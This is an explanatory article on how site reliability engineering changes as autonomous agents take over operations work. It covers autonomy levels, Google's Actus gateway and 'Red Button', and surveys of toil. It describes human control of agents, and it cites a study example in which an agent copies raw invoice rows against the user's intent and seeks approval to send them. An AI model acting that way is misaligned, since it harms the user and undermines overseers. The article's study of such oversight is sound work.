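# Human oversight of autonomous operations: how engineers' work changes and how trust in automation is built

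## What operators do and what autonomous operations are

Autonomous operations means running a computer system so that software detects problems, chooses a response and carries it out without a human approving each action. This is done on large, live systems such as search engines, online shops, payment services and the networks inside cloud data centres. A system's operators are the engineers responsible for keeping it working, whether they do the work by hand or supervise software that does it. Many are called site reliability engineers, a role Google created more than twenty years ago. Ordinary software took over parts of their work long ago, and since about 2025 companies have also been giving some of it to agents. Agents are AI systems, usually built on a language model, that pursue a goal by repeatedly observing and using tools.

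Scale is the usual reason for making operations autonomous. *From Reactive to Autonomous* (Malik, 2026) reports about 3,000 incidents a day in a cloud network of more than 12 million devices. An incident is a period when a service fails its users or is at credible risk of failing them.

### One fault, handled by hand

An online shop might keep its orders in a database. One copy of the database, the master, accepts new orders. Other copies, the replicas, run in other locations and copy the master's changes. At three in the morning the machine that holds the master fails, and customers who try to pay get an error.

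Monitoring software measures the shop against a service-level objective, a numerical target for how well the service must work, such as being available 99.99% of the time. The errors threaten that target, so the software sends a page, an urgent alert, to the engineer on call, who answers alerts about the live system at any hour during a set shift. Google's *Being On-Call* gives typical response times of five minutes for services that people use directly and thirty minutes for less urgent ones. The five-minute response is needed because a 99.99% target allows only about 13 minutes of downtime per quarter, and an engineer who takes ten minutes to reach a laptop has already used most of that. Night shifts damage people's health, so Google prefers to split a rotation between distant sites, with each covering its own daytime.

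The engineer first judges how serious the trouble is. Google's *Effective Troubleshooting* recommends "stopping the bleeding" first and resisting the natural urge to look for the root cause. The engineer still has to do some diagnosis, because different faults need different remedies. The network between the shop's application server and the database may have failed, or the database may be refusing connections. Logging in with the application's own credentials tests for a refusal, and a ping, a minimal message that asks a machine to reply, tests the network. Either test can mislead. For example, if a firewall admits only the application server, a ping from the engineer's own workstation will fail even when the network is healthy. Tonight the database machine answers neither test, wherever the engineer tries from, so the engineer concludes that it is dead.

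The remedy is a failover, which makes one of the replicas the new master and points the shop at it. This is a mitigation, an action that stops the harm whether or not it removes the cause. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a payment service whose new release slowly fills the memory. Restarting the service lowers response times for a while, but a rollback, which returns the service to the previous release, removes the cause.

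To carry out the failover, the engineer opens a runbook, a written procedure for diagnosing or fixing a known kind of fault, and works through its commands one at a time. A failover of Google's advertising database used to take 30 to 90 minutes. Even the quickest would use more than twice the quarterly downtime allowance of a service with a 99.99% target. The engineer then checks that the error rate is falling and the backlog of waiting orders is draining, since a service with a long queue has not yet recovered.

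Operations teams track two averages. Mean time to mitigate is the average time until the harm stops, and mean time to resolve (MTTR) is the average time until the fault is dealt with. Malik (2026), in *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale*, measures the latter from the creation of the incident to its verified resolution. Google has also used MTTR for "mean time to repair", so two companies' MTTR figures may not cover the same span. A timeline from the technical publisher O'Reilly shows why time to mitigate matters to users by comparing two responses to the same outage. The damage ends sooner if the engineer mitigates at once and investigates afterwards than if the engineer leaves the outage running while looking for the perfect fix.

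After an incident, the engineer writes a postmortem, a review with a full timeline that focuses on events and blames nobody. At Google, the work on an incident, from root-cause analysis to the last follow-up repair, takes six hours on average, so the company sets a limit of two incidents per twelve-hour shift.

If another database master fails next month, somebody will have to go through the same steps again. Engineers call such work toil: repetitive manual operations work that grows with the system and leaves no lasting improvement. Google's *Eliminating Toil* gives the example of a web server whose temporary directory fills up. An engineer logs in and deletes old log files, and some time later the directory fills up again. Google caps operational work at half of its reliability engineers' time and wants the other half to go into engineering, much of it aimed at removing toil. Runbooks are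 an obvious place to start. They list steps such as logging in to a machine, running a command and restarting a program if a certain message appears. Google calls such instructions "essentially pseudocode" because they describe a program that nobody has written yet.

### The same fault under five stages of automation

*The Evolution of Automation at Google*, from the first edition of Google's *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016), describes five stages in the development of such programs, using the failover of a database master as its running example. Google has since completely rewritten the book, but the five stages are still a clear introduction to the subject.

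With no automation, the night goes as described above.

After doing one failover too many by hand, an engineer writes a script and keeps it in a personal directory, where it helps only if the person on call knows about it. That person still gets paged and still has to establish that the master is dead and that a failover is the right response. The script then runs the steps in the same order every time. Google regards this consistency as the main value of automating well-understood procedures, because no human performs a task identically hundreds of times.

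Next, the engineer adds support for this database to a general failover script that every team uses. Now anyone on call can run it, and one correction to the script benefits every team. But the people who maintain the script do not maintain the database, so the script isn't updated when the database changes. A failover may happen only every few months, so the mismatch can go unnoticed until one is needed. Google calls this decay "bit rot". Its engineers met a severe form of the same problem in a storage cluster whose configuration left the first disk of each machine unused. A year later, a separate piece of automation treated an unused first disk as proof that a machine held no data, and erased all the data in the cluster. The data survived only because there were live copies elsewhere.

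Shipping the failover script with the database solves that problem. The team that changes the database now also maintains the script and can test the two together. The on-call engineer's night may be much the same as before, except that the script is more likely to work.

Finally, the database detects the failure and fails over without human intervention. Google's advertising team needed this automation to move its databases onto Borg, the company's system for assigning programs to machines, because Borg moved programs about once or twice a week. With manual failovers, availability would have been 99% at best. The team's targets also required each failover to take less than 30 seconds, which was too fast for any procedure involving a person. In 2009 the team finished a program called Decider that met this limit 95% of the time. Every application using the database needed changes to cope with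 a master that could disappear at any moment.

Most of Google's sequence, then, is about who maintains the automation and how close it is to the system it acts on. Only the last stage necessarily takes the decision to fail over away from humans.

### Automated and autonomous

Google also uses this history to distinguish automated systems from autonomous ones. An automated system has software around it that does what an operator used to do. An autonomous system does not need this software, or "glue", because its designers have built the task into its normal operation.

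Borg is Google's main example. Before it, Google had scripts, and later a database of machine states, that could detect a broken machine, remove its services, send it for repair and restore its configuration afterwards. All of this automation depended on knowing which machine did which job. Borg treats the machines as one pool. When a machine fails, Borg starts its programs on other machines, much as a computer moves a process from one processor to another, which no one would think of as automating an operator's task. Thousands of machines break and go for repair every day without any effort from the reliability engineers.

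The meaning of "autonomous" has since shifted. In current usage, and in the definition at the head of this section, software is autonomous if it acts without asking first. An AI agent that logs in to the shop's database at night and performs the failover unprompted meets this definition. It doesn't meet Google's 2016 standard, because it is external glue that can fall out of sync with the database, as the shared script did.

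### What language-model agents changed

Conventional automation, whether built in or not, handles faults that somebody foresaw. Suppose the shop's master database is healthy, but a release from the evening before opens far too many connections to it, and it starts rejecting customers' requests. An automatic failover might promote a replica, which would then run out of connections too. A human operator would look at what had changed recently, suspect the release and roll it back. Zhao and colleagues consider fixed rules and scripts insufficient for many investigations like this, because the parts of a modern service depend on one another in changing ways and symptoms often appear far from their cause.

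An agent can attempt the work a human operator would do. *AI in SRE* (Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues) describes AI Operator, an agent that Google uses as a first responder to alerts. It runs several investigations in parallel, forms and tests hypotheses about the cause, and selects a mitigation. An engineer must approve the mitigation for critical operations, but the agent acts without approval on minor incidents. It then waits for a set period and, if the alert has not cleared, investigates again and tries something else. If it cannot find the cause, or the case is outside its safe limits, it passes the incident and all its findings to a human.

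Tests support the claim that agents can handle faults for which they have no ready-made rule, but agents still often fail. In *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026), agents had to repair live applications, and the best one passed 64.3% of the time. Some agents found the right fix and then undid it or stopped before the service had recovered. Overlapping faults are harder. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gave agents using lower-cost models about sixty faults per run, with several active at once. The agents often traced a fault to its source but hardly ever repaired it in time, and a plain rule-based runbook outscored all but one of the nine other methods. Malik's *From Reactive to Autonomous* says autonomous agents can handle novel situations by combining what they know, but Malik's companion paper on the system's design says rare and novel failures still need human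 expertise.

Automation has also become harder to predict. An engineer can read a failover script and know what it will do. A language model's output varies from run to run, and *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) distinguishes variation in whether the agent succeeds, which steps it takes, and what the attempt costs. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) found that an agent operating ordinary desktop software can complete a task once and may fail the next time, even with the same task and model. Operators therefore have less reason to trust a procedure because it worked last time. In *AI in SRE*, an article from Google, Malesevic and Heiser call the new systems "very powerful and not always deterministic", and see no need to replace conventional automation that already works.

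Agents that can change a system are still rare in the research literature. Of the 22 language-model systems that Zhao and colleagues audited, 14 only advised an engineer, six could investigate the system but not alter it, and two could make changes within tight restrictions.

### Malik's five generations

Malik, who works on Microsoft's Azure cloud network, divides this history into five generations. He bases them on how work is split between people and software, whereas Google's stages mostly track where the automation is located. His scheme also includes AI.

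| Generation | How the work gets done | The human's role | Characteristic failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Manual | Engineers log in to devices and type commands | Investigator and executor | Knowledge leaves with senior staff |
| 2. Scripted | Engineers choose a script and start it | Triggerer and supervisor | Thousands of scripts with no clear owner |
| 3. Rule-based | A defined event sets off a defined action | Handler of exceptions | Silence or a wrong action when no rule fits |
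| 4. AI-assisted | AI analyses the incident and recommends a remedy | Decision maker | Engineers tire of recommendations and ignore them |
| 5. Autonomous | Agents diagnose and act within set limits | Auditor and policy setter | Agents drift into actions that nobody has validated |

The table shows a less steady transfer of authority to software than the numbering suggests. Rule-based automation already acts without approval, whereas AI-assisted operation returns the decision to a person, which makes it slower for familiar faults because the remedy has to wait. Companies also use more than one generation at a time. Malik's own organisation started with mostly scripted operations and some rules, and had 847 runbooks, about 60% of them partly automated. The scheme is one practitioner's generalisation from one very large network, and the order of its steps may not hold elsewhere.

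## How the engineer's job changes

In the last of Malik's five generations, the engineer audits and sets policy rather than answering pages. The software, rules and limits that an engineer writes for an automated system handle every later incident of the kind they cover, whereas resolving an incident by hand restores one service once.

When the online shop's master database failed at three in the morning, the engineer on call had to judge whether that one machine was dead. The designer of an automatic failover has to decide, perhaps months before a failure, how many checks must fail, and from how many places, before the software treats any master as dead. The designer must also decide what happens if the most up-to-date replica lacks the last few orders, and when the software should give up and page a human. A wrong decision does harm at every failover until somebody corrects it, but one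 correction applies to every later failover. Google likewise says that shared automation platforms centralise mistakes.

Google's chapter on automation describes at length two cases in which engineers moved from the first kind of work to the second. In one, the automation decayed badly before Google found an arrangement that lasted.

### The advertising database

From 2005 to 2008, a team of Google's reliability engineers looked after the MySQL database behind the company's advertising products. They thought the database was in good shape, and because they had already automated the worst of the routine work, they had time to plan a larger change, moving it to Borg. Borg would restart broken copies of the database automatically and let several databases share one machine.

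Borg moves programs so often that the team first had to automate failovers, which took 30 to 90 minutes by hand. The tool it wrote, Decider, usually completed them in less than 30 seconds. After the move to Borg, the time the team spent on mundane operational tasks fell by 95%, and the failure of a single database program no longer paged anyone. The engineers saved more time by using those hours to automate other tedious jobs. Eventually they automated changes to the database's schema (the definition of its tables), and the total cost of operational maintenance fell by nearly 95%. About 60% of the hardware became free for other uses. The engineers went on to improve other parts of the infrastructure, though Google writes that some might say they had automated themselves out of a job.

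Google doesn't explain how it measured the 95% reductions, and they come from one team. Some of the work also shifted to developers, who had to adapt their applications. Even so, the team got rid of a chore and put the time into engineering, as advocates of autonomous operations promise. Conditions were favourable because a failover is a narrow, well-defined task, the people who automated it already ran the database, and they kept the time they saved.

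### The cluster turnups

A cluster is a large group of machines that Google manages together, and a turnup is the work of bringing a new one into service. Engineers install power, cooling and network connections, then the first racks of machines, then basic services such as storage, and finally the products that people use. Some services had more than a hundred components that depended on one another, and one wrong setting could cause an outage. Google opened a new cluster every few months, about as often as the responsible team hired someone, so it used turnups to teach new engineers how services worked internally.

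Engineers began with scripts that sped up installation. They then built Prodtest, automatic tests that checked whether each service in a new cluster had the right configuration. Bringing a cluster into service still took six weeks or more after its network was ready. Senior management announced that five clusters would have working networks on the same day, three months later, and asked for all of them to be in service within a week. The engineers paired each test with a program that fixed the problems it found. A small group could now take a cluster from a working network to serving 1% of search and advertising traffic in a week or two.

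Google later judged this design "deeply flawed". It depended on every fix being safe to run repeatedly, but some weren't. Some tests also passed on one run and failed on the next, so a false failure could trigger a fix that left the system in an inconsistent state.

The larger problem was who looked after the automation. Google compares automated processes on competence (how accurate they are), latency (how long their steps take once someone starts them), and relevance (how much of the real process they cover). At first, the teams that owned the services ran their own turnups. Competence and relevance were high because the owners knew when something had changed and could correct the automation, but latency was poor because they did the work in their spare time or gave it to new engineers.

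To save time, many owners told a single turnup team which automation to run. With everyone in one room, turnups became much faster, and for a while they were accurate too. But the systems were changing more than a thousand times a day, and the people now affected by faults in the automation weren't experts in the services. The automation lost relevance as services acquired steps it lacked, and competence as new settings made its existing steps fail. Turnups stayed fast for some time, which hid the decline, but eventually they became slow again.

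Google blames the incentives it had created. The turnup team's job was to finish the current turnup quickly, so it had no reason to clean up shortcuts that would cause problems for the service's owners later. The owners no longer ran the automation, so they had no reason to make their services easy to automate. Product managers whose schedules didn't suffer from poor automation would always put new features first.

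An unrelated security programme led to the solution. Much of the automation worked by logging in to machines with full administrative rights, and Google wanted to cut those rights to a minimum. It replaced the logins with Admin Servers, programs that make only specified changes and log who requested them. Google then made each service's owners responsible for an Admin Server that could carry out their part of a turnup on request. They could change its inner workings as long as it still handled the same requests. The process became fast and accurate, and stayed so even as the number of teams and services seemed to double each year.

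Designing a system that does the operational work is therefore a continuing job, and the turnup team could not do it well from outside. The same is probably true for AI agents, because their instructions and runbooks also describe services that keep changing.

### From operator to architect

Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe the engineer's job at Google as moving "from operator to architect". They expect agents to take over low-level mitigation and engineers to do several other kinds of work instead. They consider it counterproductive to preserve manual skills that don't scale, although Google's earlier chapter warned that operators who lose practice may be unable to step in when automation fails.

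Part of the engineer's job is now setting guardrails, the limits that apply whatever an agent decides. For example, before an agent can drain a cell, which means directing users' traffic away from one group of machines, a separate control program checks that the remaining machines have enough capacity and that not too many such actions are happening at once. In a manual incident, the engineer would have looked at the capacity graphs, but now the engineer writes the check, which applies to both humans and agents.

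Engineers also curate what Google calls Golden Data, expert-verified records of the right response to past incidents. Google scores its agents against these records. Engineers also decide which actions each agent may take on its own and when to withdraw that permission.

The volume of code also changes how engineers review it. Google's engineering organisations are aiming for about four times as many code changes as before, with AI writing much of the code. Papapanagiotou and colleagues argue that people who try to read all of it line by line will tire and start approving changes without checking them properly. They want engineers to review designs, intent and policies instead. An engineer would work out a detailed specification with the AI and approve it before the AI generates any code. The agent that writes the code must also be separate from the agent that tests or reviews it, so that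 the same misunderstanding doesn't affect both the code and the checks on it.

Faster change also makes it harder to roll back a release, which is how a human operator would probably fix the shop's faulty one. If dozens of other changes have gone out since the last good version, returning to it may remove a security patch or an important repair. Google's answer is to have AI write targeted corrections and to build in switches that can immediately turn off one piece of code, though someone has to design those switches before an incident.

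Much of this is still a plan, and Papapanagiotou and colleagues write about what human expertise "will focus on". Many operators want something more modest. *To Copilot and Beyond* (2026) surveyed developers, including 101 people who work on infrastructure and operations. This group wanted AI to take over toil but insisted on human approval before it changed a live system. One respondent wrote that "AI is not a system administrator." About 41% of the group wanted help understanding an incident, such as finding out which services it affected and which recent changes might have caused it.

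### Where the saved time goes

Companies that sell operations software usually promise that automation will free engineers to build. *Your Top Engineers Should Be More than Expensive Button-Pushers* (Scott, 2025) makes this case for PagerDuty, whose products alert engineers and automate incident response. Scott's examples include the energy company Schneider Electric, which automated the closure of 40% of its incidents and eliminated 5,000 manual notifications a month. Those numbers measure how much work the software took over, but not what the engineers did instead.

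Malik comes closer, reporting that Azure's network organisation freed 40% of on-call engineering time for "proactive improvement work". The figure comes from a programme of about 18 months in which the organisation moved from scripts to autonomous agents. Malik doesn't explain how the time was measured or how much of the improvement work was design, so the figure is best read as the organisation's estimate of its own success.

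Surveys give a less encouraging picture. *The SRE Report 2026* (2026), the eighth edition of a survey by the monitoring software vendor Catchpoint, is based on 418 responses from people in all types of reliability roles, collected in July and August 2025. Asked "Around what percent of your work, on average, is toil?", respondents gave a median answer of 34%. A quarter said 20% or less, and a quarter said 50% or more.

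The median had been 20% a year earlier. According to Catchpoint, reported toil declined gradually between 2020 and 2024, then rose in the 2025 edition, which drew on more than 300 professionals, and again in 2026. In IT Brew's *AI is adding to not lifting burden for SRE professionals* (2025), Catchpoint's chief executive, Mehdi Daoudi, attributed the first rise to understaffed teams and the rush to adopt automation and AI, which he said meant more "going back and fixing things".

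Catchpoint also asked respondents whose organisations had adopted AI, "Has AI adoption in your organization increased or reduced toil?" Overall, 49% said toil had decreased, 35% saw no change and 16% said it had increased, but the answers varied greatly with rank.

| Respondent's position | Toil decreased | No change | Toil increased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual contributor | 38% | 39% | 23% |
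| Team lead | 39% | 32% | 29% |
| Manager | 55% | 36% | 9% |
| Director | 60% | 29% | 10% |

In Catchpoint's interpretation, AI "redistributes" toil. Managers notice that summaries arrive sooner and meetings are shorter, but engineers have to maintain the new tools, adjust prompts, check the AI's suggestions and explain its actions to others. They also have to recover when an automated step has acted on incomplete data.

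These answers don't establish that AI caused the rise from 20% to 34%. Respondents were estimating their own work, and a change in who answered could account for part of the rise. Half the respondents credit AI with reducing toil, but the median may still have gone up because the total amount of operational work grew faster than AI could remove it. Catchpoint mentions a related hypothesis from Google's DORA research group, that teams fill the capacity they regain with more operational work. The survey is also mostly about AI that assists people, and only 18% of respondents said their organisation was already implementing agents.

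A later survey shows the same gap between ranks. In February 2026, NeuBird AI, which sells an operations agent, surveyed 1,039 people who work in or manage operations at organisations with at least 100 employees (*New Study Finds Alert Fatigue Has Become a Production Reliability Risk*, 2026). Among top executives, 35% said AI had significantly reduced toil, compared with 12% of practitioners. Part of the gap may come from disagreement about whether the AI is in use at all. While 74% of the executives said their organisation actively used it for incident management, only 39% of the practitioners did. NeuBird AI suggests that executives are reporting what the company has bought, while practitioners are reporting what is running.

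*The State of SRE and Platform Engineering* (2026) is a survey by Dynatrace, another monitoring vendor. In its commentary on the results, Dynatrace says toil has often shifted instead of shrinking, because engineers now validate AI outputs and supervise automated decisions. Some of the new work is keeping AI products running for customers and colleagues. Monitoring AI models was the most common task among respondents in reliability engineering, at 67%, ahead of incident response.

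All three companies sell remedies for the problems they describe. Still, Catchpoint and NeuBird AI both report that the people closest to the work see less benefit than those above them do, a finding that doesn't obviously help their sales.

None of these surveys measures whether engineers spend the time they save on design. DX, a company that measures software developers' productivity, tracks something similar with its innovation ratio, which compares time spent on new features with time spent on maintenance. DX's *AI in engineering Q2 2026 benchmarks research readout* (2026) reports that this ratio rose by only about one percentage point. DX's *State of AI impact in engineering Q2 report* shows that the median company's quarterly spending on AI rose from about $1,500 to about $44,000 over a year. DX thinks meetings, interruptions and waiting for reviews can easily take up the hours saved.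 In one company, cutting unnecessary meetings raised developers' output about twice as much as AI did. Operators also have to answer pages, so they may find it even harder to keep the saved time for design.

*Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation* (D'Antonio and Xie, 2025) is a small study at Amazon Web Services of one kind of design work, improving the runbooks that an agent uses. It followed a team of eight on-call engineers through 232 incident tickets over 17 weeks. An agent read each new ticket, searched the runbooks and posted a first assessment. In the second half of the study, the agent also compared that assessment with what had solved the problem and suggested edits to the runbook.

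The company expected engineers to update runbooks after incidents but didn't enforce it, and active incidents took priority. D'Antonio and Xie found no clear link between the number of tickets and the number of updates, even after the agent began suggesting updates. During the first eight weeks, engineers submitted six updates in a week with three tickets and only one in a week with fifteen tickets. This is consistent with people improving the system when they have a quiet week, but the study is too small to establish this. The agent's suggestions saved some effort, but an engineer still had to find time to review them.

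Google's advertising team had that time. In principle, all of Google's reliability engineers have it too, because the company caps operational work at half their time. Few other employers protect engineers' time like this, even for learning. In Catchpoint's survey, only 6% of respondents had protected learning time, and most engineers spent only three or four hours a month learning.

### Identity, careers and rewards

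Even engineers who have the time may not want the new job. Malik lists cultural resistance among the main barriers to autonomous operations. He describes engineers who built their careers on hands-on troubleshooting and feel threatened when software takes it over. Scripts mostly took over typing, but an agent that investigates an incident takes over diagnosis, the part of the job that tends to earn engineers their colleagues' respect.

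Research on other occupations suggests that this difference matters. *Generative AI & Changing Work* (2025), a review of studies of how people adapt their jobs to AI, found that some practitioners felt threatened when they gave up tasks they saw as central to their profession, while others redefined their role and saw AI as a chance to grow. Seniority may affect what people fear losing. *Role and Identity Work of Software Engineering Professionals* (2026) summarises an interview study of 11 engineers at a large software organisation, in which junior developers worried about ownership of their work and senior developers worried about responsibility for the code and control over it.

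The most detailed recent study, *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (Alami, Paja and Tiwari, 2026), draws on interviews with 21 people at a large Danish software company, one year after it began promoting AI tools. Interviewees described anxiety about answering for the AI's work, disruption to their sense of craft, lower job satisfaction, heavier mental workloads and distress about the future. Few of them opposed AI, and light and heavy users alike reported these problems, so a company that treats every complaint as resistance would misread its staff. The interviewees build software for clients and don't necessarily run live systems, so the findings apply to operators only by analogy. Still, checking an agent's diagnosis at night seems likely to cause similar strains.

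Some of the pressure came from the company's own choices. It appointed "AI ambassadors" to speed up adoption and asked staff to rate their use of AI against a maturity model. The rules on what staff could do with the tools were also unclear. Alami and colleagues recommend clarifying those rules, no longer tying adoption targets to how individuals are measured, and counting the checking of AI output as real work. The last recommendation also applies to the operators in Catchpoint's survey, because a director can easily overlook their new checking duties.

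*Technostress in the Age of AI* (2026), a preliminary study of software professionals, reports particular concern about junior positions, because AI increasingly does the work that companies used to give to less experienced developers. Participants were also unsure which kinds of expertise would keep their value, although some saw AI mainly as an opportunity. In operations, tedious work can also serve as training. At Google, new hires learned what was inside a service by doing cluster turnups, so a company that automates such work needs another way to teach it.

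The change is often difficult for experienced engineers because of what their organisation rewards. Everyone notices the engineer who rescues the shop at three in the morning, but one who wrote a rule that prevented an outage may get no credit, because nothing happened. Malik recommends career paths that reward teaching AI over "heroic troubleshooting", with promotion open to people who record operational knowledge, design safety limits or govern agents. He also recommends rewarding engineers for automation rather than for the number of tickets they close. He bases these recommendations on experience and doesn't describe any promotion scheme that Azure adopted or its effects.

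Organisations have reported smaller measures. At Amazon Web Services, D'Antonio and Xie briefly trained the engineers and stressed that they still made the decisions, partly to prevent reluctance. By the end, the team was pushing for long-term use of the agent. In the Danish company, Alami and colleagues saw managers acting as a buffer for their teams. Google has tried to make one of the new duties easier. When an engineer marks an incident as mitigated, software proposes a record of what fixed it, and the engineer can accept, correct or reject the proposal without leaving the incident tool.

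## What is handed over at each level of autonomy

Operators who supervise an agent have to decide what it may do without asking them, and they cannot decide this from its skill alone. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, compare an agent with an employee who could do a job unaided but must get approval before starting. Their framework, developed at the oil company ExxonMobil, rates each system separately on capability (what it can do) and authority (what the organisation permits). Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, likewise treat autonomy as a design decision. An agent whose only tool is a calculator may run all day unsupervised, while one with many powerful tools may consult its user before every step.

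Zheng and colleagues treat a system's capability as the upper limit on its authority. Reviewers first establish what the system can do, then choose a level of authority at or below that limit according to the possible harm, whether people can reverse it and who will answer for it. Applied strictly, this rule fits operations badly. Decider, the program that failed over Google's advertising database, could do only one narrow job, yet Google let it act alone. Zheng and colleagues also say that a less capable system may have more freedom within a tightly limited scope, which describes Decider better.

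Zhao and colleagues define a system's authority as the strongest action it takes without a new human decision. This definition depends on observed behaviour, so a larger or more fluent model has no more authority than a small one until someone grants it. Evaluations often confuse authority with capability, and *Defining AI Agents* (2026) notes that most assessments of agents' autonomy rely on capability benchmarks. A benchmark can show that an agent can take a data centre out of service, but not whether it should be free to do so during the busiest hour of the evening.

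### Four functions

Scales of autonomy are older than AI agents. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for controlling undersea machines remotely. In 2000 Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens refined the idea by dividing a task into functions that automation can perform. The American research organisation MITRE summarises these as gathering information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out.

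Designers can automate each function to a different degree, so a single number may not show which functions a system automates. The failover script in an engineer's personal directory automates only the last function, because the engineer has already found the fault and chosen the remedy. An AI assistant that analyzes the graphs and suggests a cause automates only the first two. Because the two tools automate different functions, it makes little sense to ask which is more autonomous.

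Choosing an action is the most delicate function to hand over, and the older scales divide it into many steps. PetroWiki, a reference work for petroleum engineers, reproduces a revised, eight-step version of Sheridan and Verplank's scale. At step five the computer chooses an action and "performs it if human approves". At step six it "performs it unless human disapproves". If the engineer can't respond because their phone has no signal, a step-five system does nothing about the fault, while a step-six system goes ahead. At step seven the computer acts first and then informs the human.

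### Google's levels and Malik's

Papapanagiotou and colleagues define Google's levels, L0 to L4, by five functions: monitoring, investigation, approving a change, carrying it out, and multi-step resolution. Multi-step resolution means trying a remedy, watching the result and changing the approach if it fails. Malik's levels for Azure's network describe the whole arrangement between agent and engineer.

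| Level | Google: software does | Google: a human does | Malik |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Monitoring | Everything else | Advisory: the agent suggests, a human executes |
| 1 | Monitoring, investigation | Approval, execution, multi-step resolution | Supervised: the agent executes after a human approves |
| 2 | Monitoring, investigation, execution | Approval, multi-step resolution | Monitored: the agent acts alone, a human reviews afterwards |
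| 3 | Monitoring, investigation, approval, execution | Multi-step resolution | Autonomous: the agent acts without human involvement in approved categories |
| 4 | All five functions | None of the five | Self-improving: the agent can also refine its own procedures |

The same level number means different things on different scales. An agent that prepares a change and waits for permission is at level 2 on Google's scale but level 1 on Malik's, where a level 2 agent doesn't wait for permission. On the scale Zhao and colleagues use for research systems, a level 2 agent can query monitoring data but cannot change anything. A team that buys a "level 2" agent needs to find out which scale the seller is using.

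Malik treats review after the fact as a level of its own. Google does not, and mentions only that humans are often notified of L3 actions. Google's approach makes sense in that review cannot stop an action that has already happened, so Malik's level 2 and level 3 agents hold the same authority when they act. But Malik's distinction captures a difference in the engineers' workload, because at level 2 somebody has to read every case. Review is also more useful when an action can be reversed. An engineer who finds a mistaken traffic change the next morning can still undo it, but one who finds a mistaken deletion may only be able to prevent the next one.

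The two scales also differ at the highest level. Google's L4 agent can handle longer and less predictable incidents, whereas Malik's top-level agent can change the procedures it will follow in later incidents. Google's boundary for L4 is also unclear, because AI Operator, its agent for answering alerts, already tries a new strategy when its first remedy fails. This resembles the definition of L4, but Google places the agent at L2 and L3. Neither scale has a level for an agent that announces an action and proceeds unless somebody objects.

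### One drain at every level

Suppose the online shop now runs in several data centres and one of them starts returning errors. A possible remedy is to drain that centre by sending its customers to the others.

At L0, monitoring software pages the engineer, who compares the data centres, suspects a network fault at one of them, checks that the others have room and enters the commands.

At L1, an agent makes the comparison before the engineer starts investigating, then reports a probable network fault and suggests a drain. The engineer still decides and acts, so a bad suggestion does harm only if somebody believes it. Zheng and colleagues point out that poor advice can degrade human decisions even when the agent has no access to the system.

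At L2, the agent also prepares the drain. It can do a dry run, which predicts the effect without changing anything. The engineer approves the plan and the agent executes it. The engineer no longer types the commands, and so loses the pauses between them, when they might have noticed an odd reading.

At L3, the agent drains the data centre and notifies the engineer. Engineers exercise their judgement beforehand, when they write the conditions for a drain, such as how much spare capacity the other sites must have. Zheng and colleagues expect that once people stop supervising individual steps, more failures will come from faults in design than from faults in execution. On Malik's scale, an engineer would read the record of the drain afterwards at level 2 but not necessarily at level 3.

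L4 matters if the errors follow the customers to the other data centres because the fault lies outside the network, perhaps in a new release that mishandles a certain kind of order. The agent then has to recognise its mistake, restore the traffic, roll back the release and judge when the shop has recovered. At L3, an engineer would do this. An agent at Malik's level 4 could also rewrite its procedure to check for recent releases before draining traffic. Operators would then have to supervise changes to the procedure as well as the resulting actions.

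### Why a whole system has no single level

Draining a cell, which moves its customers to other data centres, may be low-risk in normal conditions but high-risk during a regional peak, according to Papapanagiotou and colleagues. At four in the morning, the other data centres can easily absorb the extra customers. At the evening peak, the extra customers could overload them and turn a partial outage into a complete one. When assessing risk, Google also considers releases in progress, other active incidents and the error budget, which is the amount of failure that the service-level objective still allows.

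Malik assigns authority by category of incident, so the same agent can act alone on a familiar fault but only advise on another. The system also sorts actions into read-only, low-risk, high-risk and destructive ones. Before acting, it estimates the blast radius, meaning how much of the network and how many customers a wrong action could affect. It checks whether spare equipment could cover the loss of the device and whether other work in progress could make matters worse. If the estimate exceeds a set limit, the system blocks the action and passes the incident to a human.

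Whether an action can be undone also matters. Zheng and colleagues contrast a coding agent, whose changes to a version-controlled repository can be reversed, with an agent whose commands to a chemical process cannot. "An L3 agent" therefore means one that may take certain actions alone under certain conditions. AI Operator operates at two levels at once because it needs approval for critical operations but not for minor incidents.

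### The gateway that lowers a request

Google enforces these distinctions with Actus, the control program that checks spare capacity before a drain. An agent that decides on a drain cannot run the commands itself. It chooses from a list of permitted tools and submits a request, which Actus turns into an exact plan. Actus then does a dry run, confirms that the action relates to an open incident and checks for other actions under way.

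If the agent has requested L3 and everything looks normal, the drain goes ahead. If the risk score is high or the live system is in an unusual state, Actus lowers the request to L2 and holds the action for an engineer's approval. The agent's authority shrinks because conditions have changed, even though it is just as capable as before. After an approved action, Actus keeps checking whether it worked. Engineers can also use a "Red Button" to pause every agent action in progress, block new ones or withdraw L3 permission everywhere.

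Under this design, engineers don't have to approve routine drains, but they do have to decide the hard ones. The engineer gets the request at the evening peak, when customers are already seeing errors, and may not have looked at the incident before then. There is little downtime to spare, so the engineer must decide quickly, and the safety of the downgrade depends on how good that decision is.

### When approval is a real decision

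An approver with thirty seconds to judge a request may miss a problem created by the agent's earlier steps. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to judge 12 agent requests each, half of them unsafe. In one example, the user wants an auditor to receive only summary totals, but the agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and later asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and file name look fine, and only the earlier steps reveal the problem. An operator would face a similar difficulty if an agent asked to drain one data centre after several separate changes had reduced capacity at the others.

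| What the approver saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Description with exact settings | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Settings, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

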